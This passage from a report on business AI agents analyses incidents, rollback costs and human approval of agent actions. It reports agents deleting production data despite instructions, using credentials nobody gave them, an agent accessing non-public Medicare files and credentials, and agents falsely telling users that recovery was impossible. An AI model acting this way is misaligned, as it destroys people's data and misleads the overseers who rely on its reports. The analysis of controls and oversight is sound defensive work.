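After a deletion, people ask the agent what happened and whether they can get the data back. Lemkin's agent told him that recovery was impossible. PocketOS's agent wrote that deleting a volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed the deletion two days later. A language model can make such claims without having checked the backup system, and it may not have access to that system.

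The agents' explanations of their own behaviour are no more reliable. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. PocketOS's agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a confession. Both agents wrote these accounts after the event, in reply to an upset user. The accounts are consistent with the commands that ran but don't establish why the models chose those commands. The request in Railway's records is better evidence than either account.

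It is still useful for an agent to report its mistakes promptly. In the stock-option case, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. If a copy of the data had existed, this warning would have let him restore it at once. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar admission from July 2026, after Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. The developer could recover only part of the data from backups.

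Somebody who has just lost data should therefore stop the agent, leave the system as it is and check the list of backups personally. If the list is empty, they should ask the provider about copies that customers can't see. The first restore should go to a separate copy where possible, because restoring over the damaged system can destroy what remains of it.

### The three cases compared

| Case | Control that was missing | Control that failed | What worked |
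|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Separate databases for development and production | The code freeze and the instruction to show changes first | Replit's rollback, despite the agent's claim |
| PocketOS, Cursor and Railway | A token limited to its purpose; a delay on deletions through the programming interface | Written rules for the agent; backups attached to the volume | Railway's recovery, after about two days |
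| Stock-option files | A copy on another machine; a limit on deletions | The instruction to leave the originals alone; the script's safeguard; the local Git history | Nothing that restored the files |

In all three cases, the agent had an instruction that should have prevented the deletion, but it also had enough access to delete the data anyway. Crane concludes that a system prompt can only advise an agent and that enforcement has to come from the systems the agent connects to. The cases support his point about enforcement. They can't show that instructions are useless, because nobody reports when an agent follows one and leaves the data alone.

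### What publicised cases can't show about frequency

These three cases can't be used to estimate how often agents delete production data, because nobody has published the number of agent sessions with access to such data. They can't be used to estimate how often deleted data is recovered either, since the third case was included in the table because its files stayed lost.

Some incidents also get far more publicity than others. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. The forum thread about the volume deleted eleven days earlier, apparently by a person, got one reply. Companies have little reason to report a deletion they reversed from a backup in ten minutes, and they may prefer to stay quiet about one that lost customers' data. It's hard to know which of these two groups of unreported incidents is larger.

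In July 2026, several users wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files without permission, and one reported losing a production database. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautions that there is no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. OpenAI later confirmed that such deletions happen but called them rare honest mistakes, according to Jucan's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (2026). The deletions usually happened when users had given the model full access to a computer without isolating it. OpenAI's claim that they are rare is weak evidence because the company developed the model and gave no count.

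All these cases also involve coding agents, which often run with a developer's full access. An invoice agent that can access only a ledger, a supplier database and a payment queue has fewer ways to delete data, so its rate of deletions could be much lower. The company can measure part of this risk itself by logging every deletion the agent requests, including those its permissions block, so that it also learns from attempts that deleted nothing.

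## Which failures can neither control contain?

An invoice agent with narrow access probably won't delete a database, but it can still cause losses that validation doesn't stop in time and rollback can't fully repair. These losses have five main causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is irreversible | The agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor | No permission to email outsiders |
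| The effect lies in someone else's system | The agent pays the wrong account, and only the recipient or its bank can return the money | Holding the payment before it leaves |
| Somebody notices too late | A supplier asks about a missing payment after three weeks, when the money is gone | A daily comparison with independent records |
| Later legitimate work depends on the error | A manager cancels an order because of a wrong cost figure | A record of which decisions used which figures |
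| No check measures the harm | The agent pays correctly but misses discounts for early payment | A measure of missed discounts |

One failure can have several causes. The €18,000 payment to the forger is first in someone else's system, and it becomes irreversible if the forger withdraws the money before anyone notices.

### Work that depends on an error

Suppose the agent enters a €5,000 invoice as €50,000. The budget now looks exhausted, so the project manager cancels an order with another supplier, who sells the goods to someone else. Correcting the ledger takes a minute but doesn't bring back the goods. The agent's log doesn't list the cancellation, because a person made it.

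Ding and colleagues describe a method that fixes part of this problem. When a stored record turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws everything derived from it and restores each item only after checking it again. This requires a complete history of which items were derived from which, and summaries often leave gaps in that history. If the agent condenses 500 invoices, one of them wrong, into a note that delivery costs €340 on average, nothing in the note identifies the wrong invoice. Ding and colleagues found that systems that correct a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries and commitments based on the old one.

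The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work depends on it. Wang and colleagues located the original mistake in 88 failed runs from one collection. The mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

Noticing a problem often didn't lead to a repair. In the study's 95 failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29. Some response followed in 34, but none completely removed the mistaken information. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the information that had caused the problem. The tasks were question answering and programming, so the proportions may not apply to invoices. An invoice agent could still fail in this way, for example by correcting one payment but leaving the wrong account number in the supplier record.

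### Harm that no check measures

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, and then start a server with it. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Nobody changed the name back. Checking whether the server was running would have shown that the task had failed, but not that an account had the wrong name.

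A company can't write a separate check for everything an agent might change, but it can list the changes allowed for a given task and treat any other change as an error, even one nobody foresaw. Wang and colleagues judged that such rules, fixed before the task starts, would have applied to the mistake in 67% of the failed runs. Like their figure for an independent judge, this is an estimate, not a measured success rate.

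Harm within the permitted scope is harder to find. Suppose an agent pays out €20 million a day, and a tenth of that qualifies for a 2% discount if paid early. If the agent always pays on the due date, it costs the company €40,000 a day in missed discounts. Every payment has the right amount and goes to the right account, so every check passes and there is nothing to undo. Somebody has to think of measuring missed discounts, and a second checker that overlooks the same things as the first won't find them either.

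### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September.

According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), an experimental internal model was assigned to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When it struggled to find the information, it went beyond the public material and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. The review also found unauthorised activity at three other Australian public bodies.

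Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
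| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it searched its records of earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why Australian government systems had failed to detect the breach.

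OpenAI hadn't documented the incident for the first 54 of the 83 days before the email, and after documenting it, the company didn't tell the agency for another 29. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but the second depended on a decision by OpenAI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their discretion. OpenAI conceded in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it should have handled its response better.

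The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later account lists credentials among the things the model accessed. An agency can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but only if it knows about the leak. It has no similar remedy for files that someone has already read.

The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often business agents take unauthorised actions. It is better evidence of how long such an action can go unnoticed when nobody is looking for it. An invoice agent working on weekdays would process about 380,000 invoices in the 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident. A faulty agent keeps adding errors while the company waits for evidence, as the earlier calculation for a staged release showed.

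OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and staff read it almost 36 hours later. A company whose agent makes payments should agree on an emergency contact with its bank beforehand, because a delay that long may give a forger enough time.

### What the remaining errors cost

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. Checks stop 80% of these, so 40 get through. The company can undo 36 at a cost of $5 each. It can't undo the other four, which cost $2,000 each. The daily loss is

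$$36 \times \$5 + 4 \times \$2{,}000 = \$180 + \$8{,}000 = \$8{,}180$$

The four errors that can't be undone account for 98% of it. For other values, the loss is

$$L = N e\,(1-c)\,[\,5u + 2{,}000\,(1-u)\,]$$

where $N$ is the number of invoices, $e$ the error rate, $c$ the share of errors that checks stop, and $u$ the share of the remaining errors that the company can undo.

| Change | Errors left | Errors that can't be undone | Daily loss |
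|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | $8,180 |
| Undo costs nothing | 40 | 4 | $8,000 |
| Checks stop 90% of errors instead of 80% | 20 | 2 | $4,090 |
| The company can undo 95% of the remaining errors instead of 90% | 40 | 2 | $4,190 |
| Both improvements | 20 | 1 | $2,095 |
| Checks stop 95% of the errors that can't be undone and 80% of the others | 37 | 1 | $2,180 |

A faster or cheaper undo button saves at most $180 a day. This is a problem for vendors who advertise one-click rollback, because it reduces the cost of the errors that already cost the least. An undo product is worth much more if it can reverse something the company couldn't reverse before.

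Starting from these figures, raising the undoable share by one percentage point saves $798 a day, while raising the catch rate by one point saves $409. Once checks stop more than about 90% of errors, raising the catch rate saves more, because few errors remain to undo. The company may not be able to raise the undoable share if the money goes to forgers, but it can still direct its checks at the payments it couldn't recover. Before any checks, only 20 of the 200 errors involve such payments, and stopping 19 of them instead of 16 saves $6,000 a day.

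An overall catch rate can hide the opposite case. Forgers design their invoices to pass checks, so the checks may stop only half of those 20 errors. If the checks also stop 150 of the other 180, the overall catch rate is still 80%, but the daily loss rises to $20,150. A manager should therefore ask for separate catch rates for errors the company can undo and errors it can't.

Stricter checks also hold up more correct invoices. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% saves $4,090 a day. If a clerk's review costs $5, the change pays for itself as long as it causes fewer than 818 additional false alarms a day.

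The calculation uses averages, so a large loss can change the result even if it is too rare to show up in a normal week. One mistaken payment of $1 million in 250 working days adds $4,000 to the average daily loss. A company that estimated its costs from a month without such a loss would probably leave it out.

### How much can a company expect to undo?

Published research gives little basis for estimating what share can be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed had any rollback mechanism. Fewer addressed outside effects, though Ding and colleagues give no separate count. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information was corrupted, or what recovery cost.

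The survey found little work on rollback and related subjects, even though many of its searches specifically targeted them. Because of those searches, it probably overstates how common such work is. By comparison, 269 of the surveyed works dealt with retrieving stored information. The share of works covering rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

Ding and colleagues point out that tests in which agents take actions count a payment or a deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the agent kept no record that would let someone trace and repair it later. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show how much a company could undo.

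The company can estimate the share from its past payment errors by counting how many it recovered and checking how long that took and what it cost. If the company recovered the money in 45 of 50 cases, the estimate is 90%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. In the example, that range means a daily loss of about $2,600 to $17,800. Past errors made by clerks may also differ from those an agent makes.

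### Limits on access, amount and speed

A company doesn't have to undo everything if it limits how much irreversible damage the agent can do. Unlike checks, limits work even if nobody recognises the error. For example, if the lower cap for new accounts suggested earlier allows $5,000 a day across all such accounts, the company can't lose more than that a day to them, even if every one belongs to a forger.

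In the loss calculation, a $500 limit on each payment that the company couldn't recover would reduce the daily loss to at most $2,180, which is as good as raising the catch rate for those errors from 80% to 95%. The limit requires staff time, because a person has to handle every larger payment of this kind.

A limit on speed is weaker than it looks. If the agent may pay $a$ per payment and make $r$ such payments an hour, and somebody notices the problem after $t$ working hours, the most it can lose is

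$$L_{\max} = a \times r \times t$$

A limit of $2,000 per payment and five payments an hour caps the hourly loss at $10,000, but the total loss still depends on how soon somebody notices. The maximum is $40,000 if somebody notices after four hours, and $1.5 million if it takes three weeks, or 150 working hours.

Ding and colleagues cite a design that avoids this by limiting the agent's permission to a number of operations instead of a period of time. The agent could make 25 payments to new accounts, then would have to stop until a person confirmed that the money had reached the right suppliers. If each payment were $2,000, the company could lose at most $50,000 before that check, whether the agent took a day or a month. Renewing the permission out of habit, without checking the payments, would remove this protection.

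The limit also has to apply to all the agents combined. If the invoice agent divides its work among four others and each gets its own $50,000 allowance, the possible loss is $200,000. Ding and colleagues describe permission systems in which an agent can delegate only part of its own authority, and another in which delegated permission expires soon after the original agent stops running.

These limits work best where legitimate use is small. Most companies rarely pay new accounts, so they can set a low limit on those payments. A limit on all payments has to be above the €20 million a day that the agent legitimately pays out, which leaves room for very large errors. The company can usually recover a mistaken payment to a supplier it knows, but if the agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money, the company has to wait with the other creditors.

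Limits on amount and speed also give little protection when a single action causes all the harm. An agent that may send only one email an hour can still leak a price list in its first email. The company has to limit access instead, for instance by letting the agent email only addresses in the supplier record. That prevents the agent from emailing a competitor who isn't in the record, but it could still send one supplier's prices to another.

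Access limits usually control which systems an agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse those systems. OpenAI has added network restrictions and monitoring since the Medicare incident, according to Anews. But the agent was researching public health spending, so a list of approved websites could reasonably have included the portal it broke into. Similarly, Ding and colleagues point out that strict permissions don't help if a note planted in an agent's memory leads it to use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

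An agent may also get around a limit that exists only in its own software, much as PocketOS's agent used a token nobody had given it. The bank should therefore enforce the payment limits. Ding and colleagues describe a further precaution, in which a separate program holds the password and makes approved calls for the agent, so the agent never has a password to misuse.

A payment limit would not have prevented the €50,000 ledger entry from leading to a cancelled order, because the entry sent no money. The company could keep the agent's new entries out of budget reports until someone had matched them to purchase orders, but the reports would then be a day or two behind.

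## What does a manager's approval of an agent rest on?

A manager who approves the invoice agent decides how much it may pay, to whom and how fast, and accepts the losses still possible within those limits. Apart from any legal duties, the decision depends on what the company has tested, including whether it can stop the agent and undo its mistakes.

### Approving a deployment, a version or an action

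Approving a deployment means deciding that the agent may do a job at all. The manager does this a few times a year and has time to read test results. Approving a new version means deciding that the agent is still fit for the same job after a change, such as a reworded prompt. A clerk may approve single actions, such as a payment of €18,000 to a new account, dozens of times a day.

Approving an agent for deployment and approving one of its actions require different evidence. A 95% pass rate on test invoices may support a deployment, but it doesn't help a clerk judge whether a particular invoice is forged. Version rollback makes it safer to approve a new version, but no safer to approve an individual payment.

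A deployment approval also covers every later action that no check stops. For the invoice agent, a three-month approval covers about 650,000 invoices.

### A sign-off record for the invoice agent

A sign-off is a named manager's recorded decision to let an agent operate within stated limits. The entries below are invented, but they use the controls described earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The head of accounts payable approves version 14 on 1 December 2026 |
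| Job | Up to 1,000 supplier invoices an hour, ten hours a day, Monday to Friday |
| Limits that the bank enforces | €20,000 per payment; €500,000 in any ten minutes; payments only to accounts on an approved list |
| New and changed accounts | A clerk phones the supplier before adding the account to the list |
| Test results | No wrong account in 3,000 varied test invoices, so up to about ten a day remain possible; the agent held 196 of 200 forged invoices, and the approved list blocked the other four |
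| Last rollback drill | 24 November 2026. The old version was back after four minutes. The undo restored 370 of 400 supplier records and referred 30 to a clerk. Staff cancelled all 1,000 payments in the queue but couldn't recover a test payment that had left the bank |
| Who may stop the agent | Any clerk or engineer on duty, without asking first; only the head of accounts payable may restart it |
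| Triggers for automatic suspension | Three payments to wrong accounts in a day; too many errors in the sample that clerks label; more than 60 account changes waiting for a call |
| Remaining irreversible actions | Payments that a fraudster has withdrawn; confidential details in an email to a supplier |
| Reviewers | One clerk for 40 calls a day; last month the clerk caught nine of ten planted forgeries |
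| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or as soon as any part of the agent version changes |

The test results include the error rate that is still possible, because the manager is accepting that rate. Reporting only "all tests passed" would leave it out. The failed recovery in the drill is just as useful, since it shows that the company has no working way to recover money that has left the bank and must rely on the limits instead.

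Anyone on duty may stop the agent because an unnecessary stop does little harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its queued actions. Knight Capital's technicians had no clear guidance on when to stop their system.

The row on reviewers follows two other recommendations from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. A company should set a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slow the agent or add reviewers if the workload exceeds that limit. It should also plant known errors among the requests and measure how many the reviewers catch. Catching nine out of ten planted errors is encouraging, but the clerk's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%, so the company should keep planting errors to narrow that range.

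### Rollback drills

A rollback drill is a planned rollback that tests whether the procedure works. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends running drills quarterly and testing a rollback procedure for every type of change.

The invoice agent needs separate drills for version rollback and action undo, because restoring an old prompt doesn't test whether anyone can cancel a payment. Somebody who didn't build the rollback should run the drills from the written instructions, since the person who built it may be unavailable when the company needs it.

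A single rollback drill can reveal a permanent fault, such as an expired password or a missing model, but quarterly drills are poor at finding occasional faults. If rollback fails with probability $f$ each time, independently, the chance of four successful drills in a year is $(1-f)^4$. That chance is still 5% when $f \approx 0.53$, so four clean drills can't rule out a rollback that fails half the time. By the same 5% threshold, fifty-two clean weekly drills would rule out failure rates above about 6%.

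A permanent fault can also appear between drills. If it appears at a random time, a quarterly drill finds it about six weeks later on average. A cloud provider that retires a model on 14 days' notice could remove the fallback version before the next drill. The company should therefore repeat the drill whenever something the rollback depends on changes.

### Why tested undo could justify more delegation

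With a reliable undo, a manager can reasonably let the agent carry out more actions without asking first and have people check the results afterwards. Having a person review a payment beforehand is worthwhile if

$$r < p\,c\,L$$

where $r$ is the cost of the review, $p$ is the chance that the payment is wrong, $c$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches and $L$ is the average loss from an error.

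In the earlier loss calculation, which uses invented figures, 40 wrong payments out of 10,000 get past the automatic checks. An error costs $5 if the company can undo it and $2,000 if it can't, and a review costs $5. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the company can't undo any errors, a review saves $0.004 \times 0.8 \times \$2{,}000 = \$6.40$ on average, which is more than it costs. If the company can undo 90% of them, the average loss per error falls to $204.50 and a review saves only $0.65. Reviewing every payment stops being worthwhile once the company can undo about 22% of errors.

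Rollback has to work as well as the manager believes. If the manager expects to undo 90% of errors but the company can undo only 10%, the daily loss without review is about $72,000 instead of the expected $8,180. The risk of such a gap is the best argument for rollback drills. For the same reason, the average for all payments is a poor guide to payments to new accounts, where errors are more likely and can seldom be undone.

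In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the network vendor Extreme Networks argues that people should evaluate outcomes instead of reviewing every action, and that an agent should gradually earn more autonomy. That works for a bad ledger entry, which a clerk can correct the next morning, but not for a payment to a forger.

### How carefully do people review agents' work?

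Reviewing individual actions is only useful if people refuse the bad ones, and several studies suggest they often don't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with seven actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who decided on actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 such requests (40%). Others, who wrote their own permission rules first and saw a request only when those rules called for one, approved 133 of 199 (67%).

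Comparing the two rates isn't fair, because the rules had already determined which requests people saw. The overall results are more informative. Among the first 94 participants who met the study's criteria, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up, with a 95% range of 10 to 40 points. This is a warning for managers, since a sign-off is also a set of rules written in advance. But only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and a manager who has test results and weeks to prepare may write better ones.

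Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate for GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by 9.4 points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin, based on 75 reviewer-agent pairs with at least five reviews each.

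Such similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than any one agent. But all three agents may have improved over the same period, which would justify approving more of their work. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that it has too little data for a properly controlled comparison.

Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. The alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports belong to both groups. These are counts of reported problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval ends well.

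In Anthropic's experiment with auto mode, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, also considers human approval unreliable because people's attention fades, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

More review can therefore make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. After 300 harmless requests, a tired reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too. The paper argues that it is safest to send a person fewer than 100% of actions. The invented figures below illustrate this for the invoice agent. On a day with 10,000 payments, 20 of them wrong, an automatic check ranks every payment by risk and sends the riskiest ones to a person.

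| Payments sent to a person | Wrong payments among them | Share the person catches | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 90% | about 11 |
| 100 | 16 | 80% | about 13 |
| 400 | 18 | 50% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

In this example, 100 is the best of the four workloads. A real company would have to find its own best number by planting errors at different workloads.

What reviewers see also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several approval screens and found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the evidence. Turning that evidence into a statement of the consequence reduced unsafe approvals further and sped up decisions, though the size of this extra benefit is very uncertain. For the forged invoice, the statement might be "This payment goes to an account number that the agent copied from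 this invoice four minutes ago." A clerk would probably react more to that than to a log of 30 tool calls.

Reviewers who saw the statement also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw the log. A company should consider this drawback, because a reviewer can avoid all unsafe approvals by refusing every request.

### Trusting automatic passes

A clear statement on a screen can also mislead, because the reviewer may believe it even when it is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* acknowledges this and calls for a study that tests people with deliberately faulty summaries. Until someone does that study, each claim on the screen should at least link to the record it is based on.

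Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that an automated system fails to flag and following its incorrect advice. The strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Among the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks that matched their own work. An accountant who knows the suppliers may therefore do better than the participants in most experiments. But the survey covers AI recommendations, so it offers little evidence of how the same accountant would handle the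 300th approval of the day.

Automatic tests can also make careless approval look competent. Suppose five of every 100 new agent versions are faulty and the tests stop four of them. The manager then sees 96 versions, only one of which is faulty. A manager who approves all 96 without reading anything is right 95 times, and may not find out about the mistake for months. Planted faults help here too, because they give the manager more faults to find.

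### Does a safety net invite more risk?

A manager with a good undo feature may also raise the agent's limits until the benefit is gone. Suppose eight of the company's 40 daily errors can't be undone and cost $2,000 each, for a daily loss of $16,000. A better undo feature reduces the eight to four and the loss to $8,000. If the manager then feels safer and raises the payment limits, so that the remaining four cost $4,000 each on average, the loss returns to $16,000.

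The higher limits may still leave the company better off if they save enough work, even though the loss is the same. But it is a mistake for the manager to raise limits on payments that the undo doesn't cover.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether managers behave this way. The studies above compare approval screens, permission rules and reviewers over time, but none reports an experiment comparing managers who had a tested rollback with managers who didn't. A fairly simple experiment would give two groups of managers the same agent and test results, and give one group a working undo and a drill report as well. Researchers would then compare the limits the managers set, the planted errors they caught and the losses that followed.

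*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026) is the closest study, but it is much smaller. In it, 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students gave the agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were both irreversible and visible to others. Their trust fell most sharply on a moderate-stakes email task, not on a high-stakes task whose result they could verify. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the result as successful.

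These results suggest that people delegate more when they can reverse or check an action. They don't show that adding an undo button would have the same effect, and they come from students doing everyday tasks, not managers responsible for a company's payments.

### How AWS routes approvals

AWS tries to avoid routine approval by reserving people for risky decisions. Its guidance divides changes to an agent into three tiers:

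| Risk | Examples | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automatic tests |
| Medium | New tool connections, a restructured prompt, model settings | Automatic tests and review by a colleague |
| High | More autonomy, new kinds of tools, a new model, changed guardrails | Automatic tests and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

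The tests run first, so approvers never spend time on a version that fails. AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically if an approver doesn't respond, and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. Without a fallback like this, staff may abandon the change or find a way around the process.

For individual actions, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets an agent take low-risk, reversible actions on its own, calls for notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and requires approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. If nobody responds to an approval request, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the action.

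Treating changes to an agent differently from its actions is partly reasonable, because a company can withdraw a new version later but may not be able to recover a payment the agent has made. Leaving a change unapproved can also be unsafe, because the change might fix a fault.

Still, automatic approval of low-risk changes is hard to justify. Under AWS's own tiers, these changes need only automatic tests, so they shouldn't be waiting for an approver. The rule matters only if a company has added an approver, presumably because it wanted someone to review the changes. Approvers also learn from the rule that they can ignore a request without consequences.

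The classification is a bigger problem. AWS puts minor wording changes in the lowest tier on the grounds that they can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. But the €18,000 mistake began with a reworded prompt that somebody could easily have called minor, and replaying past invoices probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. For an agent that can send money, the company should treat every prompt change as at least medium risk. If it releases a change because nobody responded, it should record the change as "released without review", not "approved", and start the new version on a small share of the work.

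AWS also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, set of values or resource, and warns against approving all future actions of a type. A sign-off that let the invoice agent "make payments" without restriction would approve all future payments. The approved list, payment limits and expiry date narrow it.

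### Amazon's Kiro outage and the reported approval rule

Amazon's experience shows how an approval rule can fail. The Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of that report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Gizmodo reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that the agent was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

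Amazon disputed this in a public reply that GeekWire called unusual. It described the event as brief and blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the event. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It still introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

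Whether this counts as an AI failure or a user error makes little difference to a manager, because both accounts give overly broad access as the cause. If Gizmodo's account is right, the agent needed two people's approval only when nobody with wider permissions was using it. The company running an invoice agent should therefore test whether anyone's credentials let the agent skip an approval.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's retail website. One outage lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, who runs the website's technology, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it had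 no such requirement.

Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents obtained by CNBC are harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial. Roytburg reports that Treadwell used them to promise "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. If that rule applied to all changes, with or without AI, Amazon's denial could be literally true even though its engineers needed more approvals than before.

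In the wiki incident, a person stood between the AI tool and the website and followed the bad advice. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki was out of date. If AI tools let junior engineers produce more changes, senior engineers have more to review and less time for each change.

### What managers say they want

Surveys, most of them from vendors, show a wide range of attitudes. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, reports on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, conducted by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services and sponsored by Workato and AWS. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks.

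A year later, Zapier, which sells automation software with a built-in approval feature, surveyed 518 US directors and executives. All worked at companies with at least 100 employees and an AI governance policy. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, gives these results for Zapier:

| How the company oversees AI | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| People approve every action they can feasibly review | 26% |
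| People approve most actions | 29% |
| People step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| AI works without human approval | 15% |

The rise from 6% to 15% doesn't show that trust has grown, because the surveys asked different questions of different groups.

Gillespie claims that companies where people approve everything AI does get no better results than those where people step in only for high-stakes work, but the published figures don't compare the two groups' results. She also writes that most executives want a person involved when AI touches the budget. Yet 60% would let AI approve a budget item under $1,000 without telling them first.

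Of the executives surveyed, 38% said that using AI without review had already harmed their company. Of those executives, 49% thought their company had too much oversight, compared with 9% of the others. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight leads to careless approvals, or that companies that watch closely notice more problems. It is also possible that these companies added approval steps after something went wrong and their executives now find the extra steps a burden.

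According to SC Media, 81% of the IT and security leaders in a Rubrik survey said that monitoring and auditing agents took more time than the agents were supposed to save. Nearly nine in ten wanted to be able to reverse an agent's actions without restoring entire systems. Rubrik sells a product meant to do this, and SC Media doesn't report how many people took part. The second result is unsurprising, since few people would turn down an undo button when a survey doesn't mention its price or limits.

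Zapier's survey comes closer to how managers decide. 52% of respondents said their company decides whether to require human approval based on whether someone can undo the action. This is a sensible rule, but the survey didn't report how many of these companies had ever tested the undo. A company that has never tested it could be skipping approval for actions it can't reverse.

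## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act will require testing, human oversight and a way to stop the system, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, which don't include paying suppliers. An older US rule for stockbrokers requires automatic checks on every order and requires the chief executive to certify those checks each year. Guidance from the US and Singapore covers more kinds of agents, but it is voluntary.

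### The EU AI Act and its new dates

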